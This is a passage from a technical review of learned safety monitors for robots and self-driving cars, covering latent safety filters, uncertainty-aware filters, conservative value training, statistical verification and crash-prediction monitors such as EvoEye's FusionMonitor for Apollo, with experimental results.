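A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of D and C in the example become −0.8 and −0.52. If two more doomed states came before C, with margins of 3 and 4, their values would be −0.17 and +0.25, so the earliest state would look safe. The discounted value is never lower than the exact one, so any error from discounting makes a state look safer than it is.

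While the robot runs, a latent safety filter uses the critic as the monitor and the actor as the fallback. At each step, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If the critic's value for that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the actor's action. The threshold was 0.3 in the hardware experiments, and the check ran 15 times a second.

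### Blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. Their image-based monitor scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.987 for a network that received the car's true position and equations. These scores treat "safe" as the class to detect. When the published figures are recalculated with "unsafe" as that class, the image-based monitor has a recall of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 2.7%, compared with 95.0% and 1.0% for the other network. From 250 starting states where the exact solution could avoid the obstacle, the image-based fallback avoided it in 240 and the other network's fallback in 246.

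In the car test, after the researchers removed all right turns from the training data, the monitor marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so detecting collisions would not have helped. In one recorded failure, the monitor flagged the state at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when they had fallen. The researchers also compared the filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of failure and overrides actions whose risk exceeds a chosen level. Each system made 50 attempts.

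| System | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented almost half of the failures while still letting the robot finish the task. SQRL came close to the same failure rate only when its limit was so strict that the robot seldom finished.

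The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. To get a controller that spilled often, the researchers trained it on demonstrations in which the operator lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. Without the seal, this controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the sweets. Adding the filter reduced this to 4 of 15 runs, three of which lost a single sweet and the fourth 24% of the bag. A second controller, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter. The same filter also overrode a human operator who yanked the bag upwards. It slowed the operator's sideways movements but did not interfere with a safe grip at the open end.

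The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

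### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the model's training data never covered. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on this prediction learns that entering the area is harmless.

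Their remedy, called UNISafe, adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set. Several networks, trained from different starting weights, each predict the next latent state. They tend to agree on movements like those in the training data and disagree on others. UNISafe measures their disagreement after subtracting the random variation that the networks themselves expect, because a noisy outcome is not necessarily an unfamiliar one. If $u$ is this measure and $\epsilon$ is its threshold, the new margin is

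$$\min\{h,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The margin becomes negative if the robot has visibly failed or if the prediction is too uncertain. Reinforcement learning then spreads both kinds of failure backwards, so the fallback steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ using one value from each held-out run, a high quantile of that run's disagreement scores. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the monitor correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it caught to 43%. The measure has to account for the action as well as the predicted state. An alternative based only on the familiarity of the predicted latent state caught 56% of unsafe states, because the world model tends to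 predict ordinary-looking states even in strange situations.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
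| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without the noise correction | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter but intervened five times as often. The version without the noise correction failed slightly less often than UNISafe, but only because it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter.

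The conformal guarantee covers false alarms but not missed detections, because the calibration set contains only familiar runs. Seo and colleagues assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing disturbs the camera's view.

### Choosing the image encoder

A latent filter can only use the information its image encoder preserves. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of using networks trained on large general datasets to encode images. They either froze each encoder or fine-tuned it, continuing to train it along with the value function. They also tested encoders trained only on the robot's own data. They ran the filters for 50 episodes in each of three simulated environments and measured the average number of failure states per episode.

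Fine-tuning reduced the average number of failure states for 16 of 18 combinations of encoder and environment. The most consistent encoder was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one short vector. For a car avoiding two obstacles, fine-tuning this encoder cut the average from 4.96 to 0.60, compared with 8.18 without a filter. For a humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl, the average fell from 1.28 to 0.42, compared with 4.98 without a filter.

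In the car environment, filters using four of the six frozen encoders led to more failure states than having no filter. In the third environment, where a vehicle had to reach a goal among hazards, the fine-tuned DINOv2 filter halved the number of failure states, but its caution reduced the share of episodes in which the vehicle reached its goal from 100% to 26%.

The study also found that a good failure classifier does not guarantee a good filter. The classifier has to recognise a failure in the current image, while the value function needs features that show how the situation will develop. On the apple task, for example, the frozen R3M encoder led to 1.88 failure states per episode when the critic judged the proposed action directly, but 8.14 when the filter first used the world model to predict the next state. For the DINOv2 version that keeps separate features for each part of the image,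 using the world model reduced the number from 3.52 to 1.86. Every filter was fast enough, taking less than 20 milliseconds per step.

### Correcting errors on the unsafe side

Even with exact equations, a network learns only an approximation of the value function. Too low a value can make a safe state look unsafe, so that the robot intervenes needlessly, while too high a value can make an unsafe state look safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that the usual training method, DeepReach, penalises both errors equally. In their tests, DeepReach's value was too high in roughly a third to a half of all states. Most of those states were far enough from the boundary between safe and unsafe for the sign to remain correct, but near the boundary the error can hide a coming collision.

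ConDR trains the network to underestimate the value. The network's design keeps the value from exceeding the current margin $h$, so the network cannot mark an existing failure as safe. A training penalty pushes the value slightly below the exact solution, by an amount that depends on a chosen safety margin. A second penalty keeps the network from marking everything as unsafe.

In a six-variable model of one aircraft chasing another, ConDR reduced the share of unsafe states marked safe from 1.23% to 0.06%, but raised the share of safe states marked unsafe from 0.32% to 0.65%. The researchers also tested each network as a monitor and fallback in simulation, measuring how often the vehicles collided.

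| Simulated system | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pursuit, 3 variables | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft pursuit, 6 variables | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The aircraft runs began in states that are safe according to the exact solution, so every collision was avoidable. The other two systems are too large to solve exactly, so some of their collisions may have been unavoidable. ConDR intervened about as often as DeepReach except on the quadrotor, where it overrode 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. Raising DeepReach's threshold makes it more cautious. On the three-variable problem, this also eliminated collisions, but it required 60% to 80% more interventions than ConDR.

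An overly cautious monitor can still leave a system unsafe. Givens and colleagues removed the safety margin and the penalty for marking everything as unsafe. The monitor then missed no unsafe states, but 34.8% of the aircraft runs ended in a collision, about twice the rate without any filter. This happened because the fallback was always in control and steered using the same useless value function.

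Another approach searches for the network's mistakes and retrains it on them. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network to mark out a region that contains no failure states and that the system, once inside, never leaves under a fixed backup controller. A network that provably meets both conditions is a safety certificate. Its region can be smaller than the full set of states from which some controller could avoid failure, because the certificate covers only one backup controller.

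The earlier method searches for violations one at a time, starting from a point and moving in the direction that makes a violation more likely. It can miss violations elsewhere, which the slow verification program then has to find. Clement and colleagues instead use randomised decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and identify those that contain violations. They draw many examples from each of those boxes, retrain the network, and call the verification program once the search finds no more violations.

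On a six-variable model of a robot arm, the new method certified 70% of the states that were safe under the backup controller, up from 49% with the earlier method. It also cut the average time to produce the certified region from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. On a racing model, the earlier method produced no certificate within 150 minutes, while the new one took 29 minutes and certified 62% of the safe states. For a pole balanced on a cart, the new method was four times faster but certified a slightly smaller region, because boxes fit the curved boundary poorly.

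The researchers used the racing certificate to monitor a one-tenth-scale car. In a detailed simulation with sensor errors and steering delays, the main controller on its own crashed in all five runs, and the backup controller on its own crashed in four. The main controller combined with the certificate and backup never crashed, but the safety system was in control 58% of the time on average. The safety system also braked whenever the car was about to leave the certified region. This braking is not part of the certificate, and the experiment does not show how many crashes it prevented. A physical car then passed six obstacles without a collision on a track it had not encountered before.

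### What the guarantee still covers

The exact value function guarantees safety for any state with a positive value, if the equations are right and the fallback takes over in time. A network keeps only parts of this guarantee, and which parts depends on how engineers build and check it.

Formal verification preserves the most of the safety guarantee. If a car starts inside the region that Clement and colleagues certified, their proof shows that it will never leave. But the proof assumes that a learned model of the car under the backup controller matches the real car exactly, and that the free space on either side stays constant. Conditions on a track differ from these assumptions, as they did in the simulation where the backup controller crashed. The verified networks are also tiny, with two layers of 32 units for the main benchmarks.

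A network's design can guarantee a weaker property. Derajić calculates the distance to the obstacles directly and has a network learn only how much to subtract for the robot's motion. Since the subtracted amount can never be negative, no error in the network can make a position inside a detected obstacle look safe. The network can still subtract too little and miss a collision that has become unavoidable. ConDR can miss one too, because its theorem that the unsafe region contains every truly unsafe state applies to the exact solution of the training problem, not to the trained network.

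Engineers can also measure how often the network is wrong. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw $N$ random states from the region that a network marks as safe, simulate the learned fallback from each, and count the $k$ runs that fail. They then choose $\epsilon$ so that, if a share $\epsilon$ of the region were unsafe, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures would be at most $\beta$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share is no larger than $\epsilon$. If no run fails, the condition becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta$, so after 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.69% of the region is unsafe.

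Accepting a few failures can make the usable region much larger. For three cars avoiding one another, Lin and Bansal could certify 56% of the state space as at least 99.999% safe, or 81% of it as at least 99.974% safe. Like the conformal guarantees, these figures are averages, in this case over random starting states in a simulator.

Latent filters have no comparable guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would protect the robot only in the world as its model represents it, and that errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Tests on the real robot can still provide statistical evidence, but each run takes time. If the 15 filtered runs with the Skittles bag were independent, the four spills would show with 95% confidence only that the spill rate is below about 51%.

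## A driving monitor trained on simulated collisions

Nobody can write equations for how other drivers will behave on a busy road, but a simulator can play out a traffic scene and record whether it ends in a crash. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) use such recordings to train a monitor for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that handles everything from sensing to steering. They run Apollo in the CARLA driving simulator and train a small network to predict collisions from Apollo's internal messages. A search program then looks for simulated traffic scenes in which the network's predictions are wrong, and they retrain the network on those scenes.

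### Labelling frames by what happens next

A frame at time $t$ is unsafe if the run's first collision happens at a time $t_{\text{col}}$ with

$$0 < t_{\text{col}} - t \le 3 \text{ seconds}.$$

If a car crashes 20 seconds into a run, the run stops there, and the frames from 17 seconds onwards are labelled unsafe and the earlier ones safe. In a run without a collision, every frame is labelled safe. The labels therefore show whether a car driven by this version of Apollo crashed within the next three seconds, not whether better driving could have avoided the crash.

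The three-second horizon comes from research on seat belts that tighten just before an impact, and Cheng and colleagues note that three seconds may not be enough to prevent one. The horizon can also lead to a state being labeled "safe" when a crash is already unavoidable but more than three seconds away. In one highway run shown in the paper, the retrained monitor raises its warning about four seconds before the collision. The warning is useful, but its first second counts as a false alarm under the label rule.

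The simulator has the exact position of every vehicle, so it can detect each collision. Apollo has to find the other vehicles using only simulated sensor readings, and the monitor receives only Apollo's messages, both in training and in use. If Apollo fails to detect a van and hits it, the van never appears in the monitor's input, but the crash still determines the labels. The monitor can therefore learn which patterns in the messages tend to come before crashes caused by Apollo's perception errors. Many earlier tests of Apollo removed such errors by feeding it the true positions of other vehicles. Recordings from real roads contain few crashes, so developers who use them often need a substitute label, such as a human takeover.

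*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives each simulated run a single label, safe or unsafe. Its monitor uses the values that a reinforcement-learning controller assigns to its possible actions to estimate the probability that the current run will end in a safety violation. On three standard benchmarks, it could predict violations about halfway through a run. This approach needs no fixed horizon, but its labels do not show how soon the failure will come.

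### From Apollo's messages to a risk score

Apollo divides driving among several modules. The monitor, called FusionMonitor, has a separate small network, or encoder, for each of four of them.

| Module | Information in each frame | How the encoder handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Position, heading and velocity of each detected object | Processes each object, then combines them |
| Prediction | Expected path of each object | Processes each path, then combines them |
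| Planning | Points along Apollo's planned path | Processes the whole path at once |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Processes the commands at once |

The number of objects changes from frame to frame, so the first two encoders combine the objects by attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights. A car cutting in can then count for more than one far behind. Another network merges the four results into one description of the frame. A temporal network processes the latest ten descriptions, and a final layer turns its output into a risk score between 0 and 1. The datasets contain about 59 unsafe frames for each collision, which implies roughly 20 frames per second, so ten frames cover about half a second.

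Training minimises the cross-entropy between scores and labels. The loss is $-\log s$ for an unsafe frame with score $s$ and $-\log(1-s)$ for a safe one. For an unsafe frame, the loss rises from 0.11 at a score of 0.9 to 2.30 at a score of 0.1, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The whole network has about 35,000 parameters. It takes 6.26 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, compared with Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. A graphics processor is slower, at 10.6 milliseconds, because starting the calculation there adds more time than the faster processing saves.

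### Warning rules that need no crash data

Cheng and colleagues compare FusionMonitor with two physical rules and one learned monitor. One of the rules, time-to-collision, divides the gap between two vehicles by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has three seconds left. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the gap is not closing and the rule gives no warning, however close they are.

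Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead sets minimum distances that leave room for a proper response. In a simplified version of the rule, suppose the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The car behind reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 60 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 35 metres, and the 30-metre gap is unsafe even though the cars are travelling at the same speed. RSS also sets minimum sideways distances. In the comparison, both rules use the positions and speeds that Apollo's perception module estimates.

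The learned alternative, SelfOracle (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*), trains only on images of normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Once trained, the network rebuilds images similar to its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. A moving average over recent frames keeps one odd image from setting off an alarm.

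The researchers do not need a crash at any stage. To set the threshold, they fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In their example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038. If they accept false alarms on 1% of normal frames, the threshold is the value that 1% of errors exceed under the fitted curve, or about 0.065.

The researchers tested SelfOracle with three driving networks on three simulated tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, the version with the highest recall caught 77% of the periods that led to a crash or to the car leaving the road. It also flagged 4.6% of safe periods in normal conditions and 11.9% in altered ones. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but no setting in the results achieves both. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in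 normal conditions to 0.2% and recall to 56%. SelfOracle performed almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to one, but the researchers warn that bad weather was present for much of each drive, so some early warnings may have been reactions to the weather rather than to the coming failure.

Failures can also come from faults inside the driving network, as well as from unusual images. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) point out in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* that SelfOracle is less sensitive to faults inside the network because it has no access to it. They tested monitors on deliberately damaged driving networks and in bad weather. An ensemble, which trains several copies of the driving network and measures how much their outputs disagree, detected most failures without a false alarm.

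Uncertainty worked less well for collisions with other road users, where a planner can be confident about a path that leads into another car. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured uncertainty for UniAD, a network that plans a path from camera images, by randomly switching off parts of the network and comparing the resulting paths. This score had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 on recorded drives and 0.50, no better than chance, in simulated emergencies.

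### Results on a highway and at an intersection

Cheng and colleagues used two traffic scenarios. In the highway scenario, six other vehicles follow, overtake, cut in and brake suddenly. In the intersection scenario, Apollo drives through a four-way junction without protection from a traffic signal while five vehicles cross its path, turn across it or merge. The researchers varied the runs by randomizing settings such as speeds and starting times, 20 for the highway and 10 for the intersection.

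| | Highway, training | Highway, test | Intersection, training | Intersection, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 107 | 100 | 177 | 177 |
| Runs with a collision | 33 | 25 | 110 | 92 |
| Frames | 63,191 | 55,147 | 54,094 | 62,382 |
| Unsafe frames | 1,947 (3.1%) | 1,475 (2.7%) | 6,490 (12.0%) | 5,428 (8.7%) |

They set every monitor's threshold on safe runs, aiming for a false positive rate of 5% or 1%. The table shows recall at each rate.

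| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Highway ROC-AUC | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% | Intersection ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 0% | 0.711 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 0.663 |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 0.688 | 26.9% | 10.3% | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 0.782 | 52.5% | 23.5% | 0.903 |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 17.6% | 0.872 | 76.3% | 54.3% | 0.965 |

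FusionMonitor did best throughout. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the physical rules do poorly on the highway because gaps and speeds can look the same before a harmless cut-in and a dangerous one. FusionMonitor also had an advantage because it trained on crashes from the same two scenarios used in the test. Its highway results were unstable, probably because they depended on only 33 training crashes. Over three training runs, recall at the 5% setting had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points.

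### Why most flagged frames are safe

The highway test set has 1,475 unsafe frames and 53,672 safe ones. With a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor flags about 693 unsafe frames and 2,684 safe ones, so about one in five flagged frames is unsafe. At the intersection, where unsafe frames are more than three times as common and recall is higher, 56% of flagged frames are unsafe.

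Crashes are far rarer on real roads than in either test set. If a car were heading for a crash once every 100 hours of driving, three seconds out of 360,000 would be unsafe. With the same recall and false positive rate, about one in 13,000 flagged frames would actually be unsafe.

False alarms tend to come in bursts, so Xiong and colleagues count a series of consecutive flagged frames as one alarm. They tested a learned collision monitor on recorded drives with four planners, looking for episodes in which the planned path came within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor caught between 34% and 54% of these episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The recordings cover only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

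### Requiring several warnings in a row

Requiring several consecutive flagged frames before acting can suppress brief false alarms. Cheng and colleagues measured how many crashes each monitor would still catch under this rule. On the highway, at the 5% setting, SelfOracle caught 97.3% of crashes and FusionMonitor caught 81.3% when one flagged frame was enough. When the rule required ten in a row, SelfOracle caught 12.0% and FusionMonitor caught 34.7%.

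SelfOracle's lead at one frame is weak evidence that it detects danger, because a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 59 frames before a crash with probability $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%. Such a monitor would almost never flag ten in a row, so the ten-frame result is better evidence that a monitor is responding to a lasting danger. By that measure, FusionMonitor still missed almost two-thirds of the highway crashes. At the intersection, FusionMonitor detected 72.1% of crashes by the same measure, compared with 44.2% for SelfOracle and at most 1.1% for the physical rules.

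When three consecutive frames were required, FusionMonitor's average lead time was 2.31 seconds on the highway and 2.48 seconds at the intersection. SelfOracle averaged 1.10 and 1.67 seconds, and time-to-collision averaged 1.22 and 1.31 seconds. The averages exclude crashes that a monitor missed.

With a lead of 2.31 seconds, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s has 46 metres in which to stop. The car from the first section could do so if it braked at once, but not after its one-second delay. At 30 m/s, it has 69 metres but needs 90 to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even if it braked immediately.

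### Retraining on the monitor's own errors

Each simulated run takes time, and a crash that the monitor already predicts adds little to its training. The search program, BlindSpotEvolver, therefore looks for runs with large prediction errors. If a run has $n$ frames with scores $s_i$ and labels $y_i$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), its error is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - y_i|.$$

To create a new run, the program picks an earlier one at random and either changes its settings slightly or draws new settings from the whole range. It makes small changes more often when the errors of similar runs are large or vary widely, because the monitor may have a weakness there. It makes them less often when it has already tried many similar runs. Specifically, it computes

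$$V = \frac{\mu + 2\sigma}{2}(1-D),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the nearby errors and $D$ rises from 0 towards 1 as nearby runs accumulate. The probability of a small change is $0.15 + 0.70V$. With a mean error of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and $D = 0.5$, $V$ is 0.1 and the probability is 22%. The other 78% of new runs come from anywhere in the range, so the search stays close to random sampling unless the errors are large.

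Averaging the error over all frames also means that missing a crash can count less than scoring a safe run too high. In a 300-frame run that ends in a crash, a monitor that scores every frame 0 misses the crash completely, but its error is only 59/300, or about 0.20. A monitor that scores every frame of a safe run 0.3 has a larger error, even if it never raises an alarm.

After every ten new runs, the program retrains the monitor on all the data and recalculates the errors. The experiment had five of these rounds. Cheng and colleagues compared this method with adding random runs and with AVFuzzer, an earlier program that searches for crashes whether or not the monitor predicts them. The table gives recall at the 5% setting. The "missed crashes" are test runs in which the initial monitor did not give three consecutive warnings at the stricter 1% setting.

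| Training data | Highway, all runs | Highway, missed crashes | Intersection, all runs | Intersection, missed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial runs only | 47.0% | 25.3% | 76.3% | 35.0% |
| With random runs added | 51.2% | 28.5% | 74.5% | 41.1% |
| With AVFuzzer runs added | 47.0% | 31.1% | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| With BlindSpotEvolver runs added | 53.9% | 39.8% | 77.6% | 47.4% |

The gains on missed crashes look large partly because the researchers chose runs where the initial monitor had failed, so almost any retrained monitor would do better on them. Against the other retrained monitors, which is a fairer comparison, BlindSpotEvolver leads by 8.7 points on the highway and 3.2 at the intersection. Over all highway runs, it beats random sampling by only 2.7 points, much less than the variation in the initial monitor's recall across repeated trainings.

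Removing parts of the search had small effects. Without the monitor's errors as a guide, the highway ROC-AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.892. Without the penalty for crowded regions, it fell to 0.875. At the intersection, neither change lowered the ROC-AUC by more than 0.003. The monitor is retrained only before deployment, not while the car is driving.

### Which signals the monitor uses

Cheng and colleagues also trained versions of FusionMonitor on fewer modules. The F1 scores are for the 5% setting.

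| Input | Highway F1 | Highway ROC-AUC | Intersection F1 | Intersection ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction | 27.9% | 0.831 | 62.9% | 0.959 |
| Planning and control | 19.8% | 0.854 | 52.0% | 0.936 |
| Control only | 11.5% | 0.797 | 51.3% | 0.932 |
| All four modules | 28.4% | 0.872 | 64.8% | 0.965 |

Most of the useful information is in the surrounding traffic, and the car's own plans add a little. At the stricter 1% setting, a version using only the predicted paths of other vehicles had a higher average F1 than the full monitor in both scenarios. Extending the history from one frame to ten improved the ranking of frames in both scenarios, but extending it to twenty made the ranking worse on the highway.

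A monitor that uses Apollo's messages instead of its networks' internal features may lose little accuracy. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) predicted when the path planned by a network called VAD would differ from a human driver's by more than two metres on average. A monitor that used the planner's internal features had a ROC-AUC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal features gave no measurable improvement.

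A high ROC-AUC can be misleading. In the same study, the driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted errors in the planned direction of travel with a ROC-AUC of 0.795. Direction errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can rank frames well just by recognising turns. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor scored close to chance.

Something similar may have happened at EvoEye's intersection. A monitor using only steering, throttle and brake commands scored 0.932 there, and SelfOracle scored 0.903 although it is trained only on normal driving. If most crashes happen just after Apollo enters the intersection, a monitor can score well by recognising that moment. Comparing only frames from inside the intersection would show how well a monitor separates dangerous crossings from safe ones.

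### Whether a warning prevents the crash

In the EvoEye experiments, Apollo does not respond to the monitor's warnings, so the experiments do not show how many crashes the warnings would prevent. They also cover only one driving system in two simulated scenarios, so they do not show how the monitor would perform at a roundabout, with another driving system or with real sensors. Only collisions count as failures, so a run counts as safe if Apollo leaves the road or ignores a stop sign without hitting anything.

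Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes. It combines UniAD's internal features with the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. In a simulator that generates realistic camera images of emergencies, the car braked to a standstill at the first warning. Collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%. A simple check for overlap between the planned and predicted paths reduced them to 33.3%, achieving much of the benefit without a learned monitor. With the learned monitor, the car collided in 0.6% of runs with a stationary obstacle but in 55.6% of runs with an oncoming vehicle. Every scene in the simulator was an emergency, so the test could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

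A monitor can also trigger responses other than stopping the car. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-written rules to check a planned path three seconds ahead. When enough recent checks show a hazard, a simpler controller takes over, steering around obstacles and adjusting the car's speed. It returns control only after a full series of checks finds no hazard. With three driving networks in CARLA, this prevented 64% of safety violations, which included collisions and running red lights or stop signs.

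A correct warning may not help if the rest of the system can overrule it. In an example from *AutoAgent0* (2026), animals cross the road and an RSS check requests braking. The software that chooses between plans scores the original plan higher, so the car keeps going and then brakes too late to avoid the animals.

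## Monitors that forecast the future and then judge it

FusionMonitor turns Apollo's messages directly into a risk score. Other monitors first forecast what the vehicle's sensors will register in the near future, then check whether the forecast is safe. The check is fairly easy, because a car that has left the track is easier to recognise than one that is about to leave it. Forecasting is harder, and its errors carry over into the result. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compared the two approaches on two simulated systems and a small physical car.

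### Safety labels and safety chances

The controllers in all three systems choose actions from camera images. The monitor receives recent images and the controller's actions and predicts whether the system will be safe a fixed number of steps later. The simulated racing car is safe while it is on the track. The cart pole, a simulated pole hinged to a moving cart, is safe while the pole leans no more than 6 degrees. The Donkey Car, a small physical car on a two-lane track, is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane.

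The label describes only the final step, so a racing car that leaves the track after 30 steps and returns before step 60 is labeled safe at a 60-step horizon. EvoEye's labels instead count a crash at any time within the horizon.

A safety label predictor outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while a safety chance predictor outputs the probability that the system will be safe. The probability is useful because camera images don't fully determine the state, so the same images can lead to different outcomes. Suppose 100 past situations looked like the present one, and the car was on the track 60 steps later in 70 of them. The best label is "safe", but the best estimate of the chance of safety is 0.7, which is too low for an engineer who tolerates only a 10% risk.

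### The two designs

The monolithic design trains a classifier to go straight from past images to future safety. The composite design inserts a forecaster.

| Component | Monolithic | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Compresses each past image | Compresses each past image |
| Forecaster | None | Predicts future latent states or images |
| Evaluator | Predicts future safety from the past | Classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe |
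| To change the horizon | Retrain the whole predictor | Forecast further ahead and keep the evaluator |

The encoder is usually a variational autoencoder, which reduces each image to 32 numbers. One variant instead describes each image with entries from a learned codebook, which limits the forecaster to a fixed set of patterns. The forecaster is either an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, or a Transformer, which compares every step in the sequence with every other.

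The researchers train the encoder first, then train the forecaster to predict the encodings of later camera images. Only the evaluator needs safety labels for training, and labelling more than 10,000 Donkey Car images took 5 to 10 hours.

*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also tests whether a predictor needs to be trained on the controller it will monitor. Predictors that take the controller's actions as input, and so can learn from several controllers at once, did about as well as those trained for a single controller.

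### Why long forecasts go wrong

A forecaster that works step by step uses each forecast as input for the next. If every step adds 1 unit of error and enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total after $k$ steps is $(1.05^k - 1)/0.05$, or about 13 units after 10 steps and 354 after 60. Real forecasters don't follow such a simple formula, but their errors build up in a similar way. Even a perfect model of the car would have this problem to some extent, because a small error in the estimated speed causes a growing error in position as the car drives.

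Many forecast images are also blurred or distorted, and in the 2023 study some had inverted colours. An evaluator trained on camera images may misclassify them even if the forecast puts the car in the right place.

### Adapting the evaluator without labels

Labelling large numbers of forecast images by hand would be slow, so Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator to each image with a method called MEMO. A program makes several altered copies of the forecast image, for example by rotating it, shifting it or changing its contrast. The evaluator gives each copy a probability of being safe, and the program averages these. If the average is $\bar p$, its entropy is

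$$-\bar p \log \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p),$$

which is highest when $\bar p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1. The program adjusts the evaluator's weights by one small step that lowers the entropy. The adjusted evaluator then classifies the image.

Suppose the evaluator gives an image a 0.45 probability of being safe, but gives three altered copies 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The copies average 0.7, so the adjustment pushes the evaluator towards "safe" and may change its answer for the original image. This helps only if the evaluator is right about most of the copies; otherwise, the adjustment makes it more confident in its mistake.

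To test the method, the researchers hand-labelled 500 badly distorted forecast images for each system.

| System | F1, original evaluator | F1, adapted | Unsafe images marked safe, original | Unsafe images marked safe, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 63.94% | 81.65% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Cart pole | 67.21% | 76.52% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Donkey Car | 93.03% | 94.14% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

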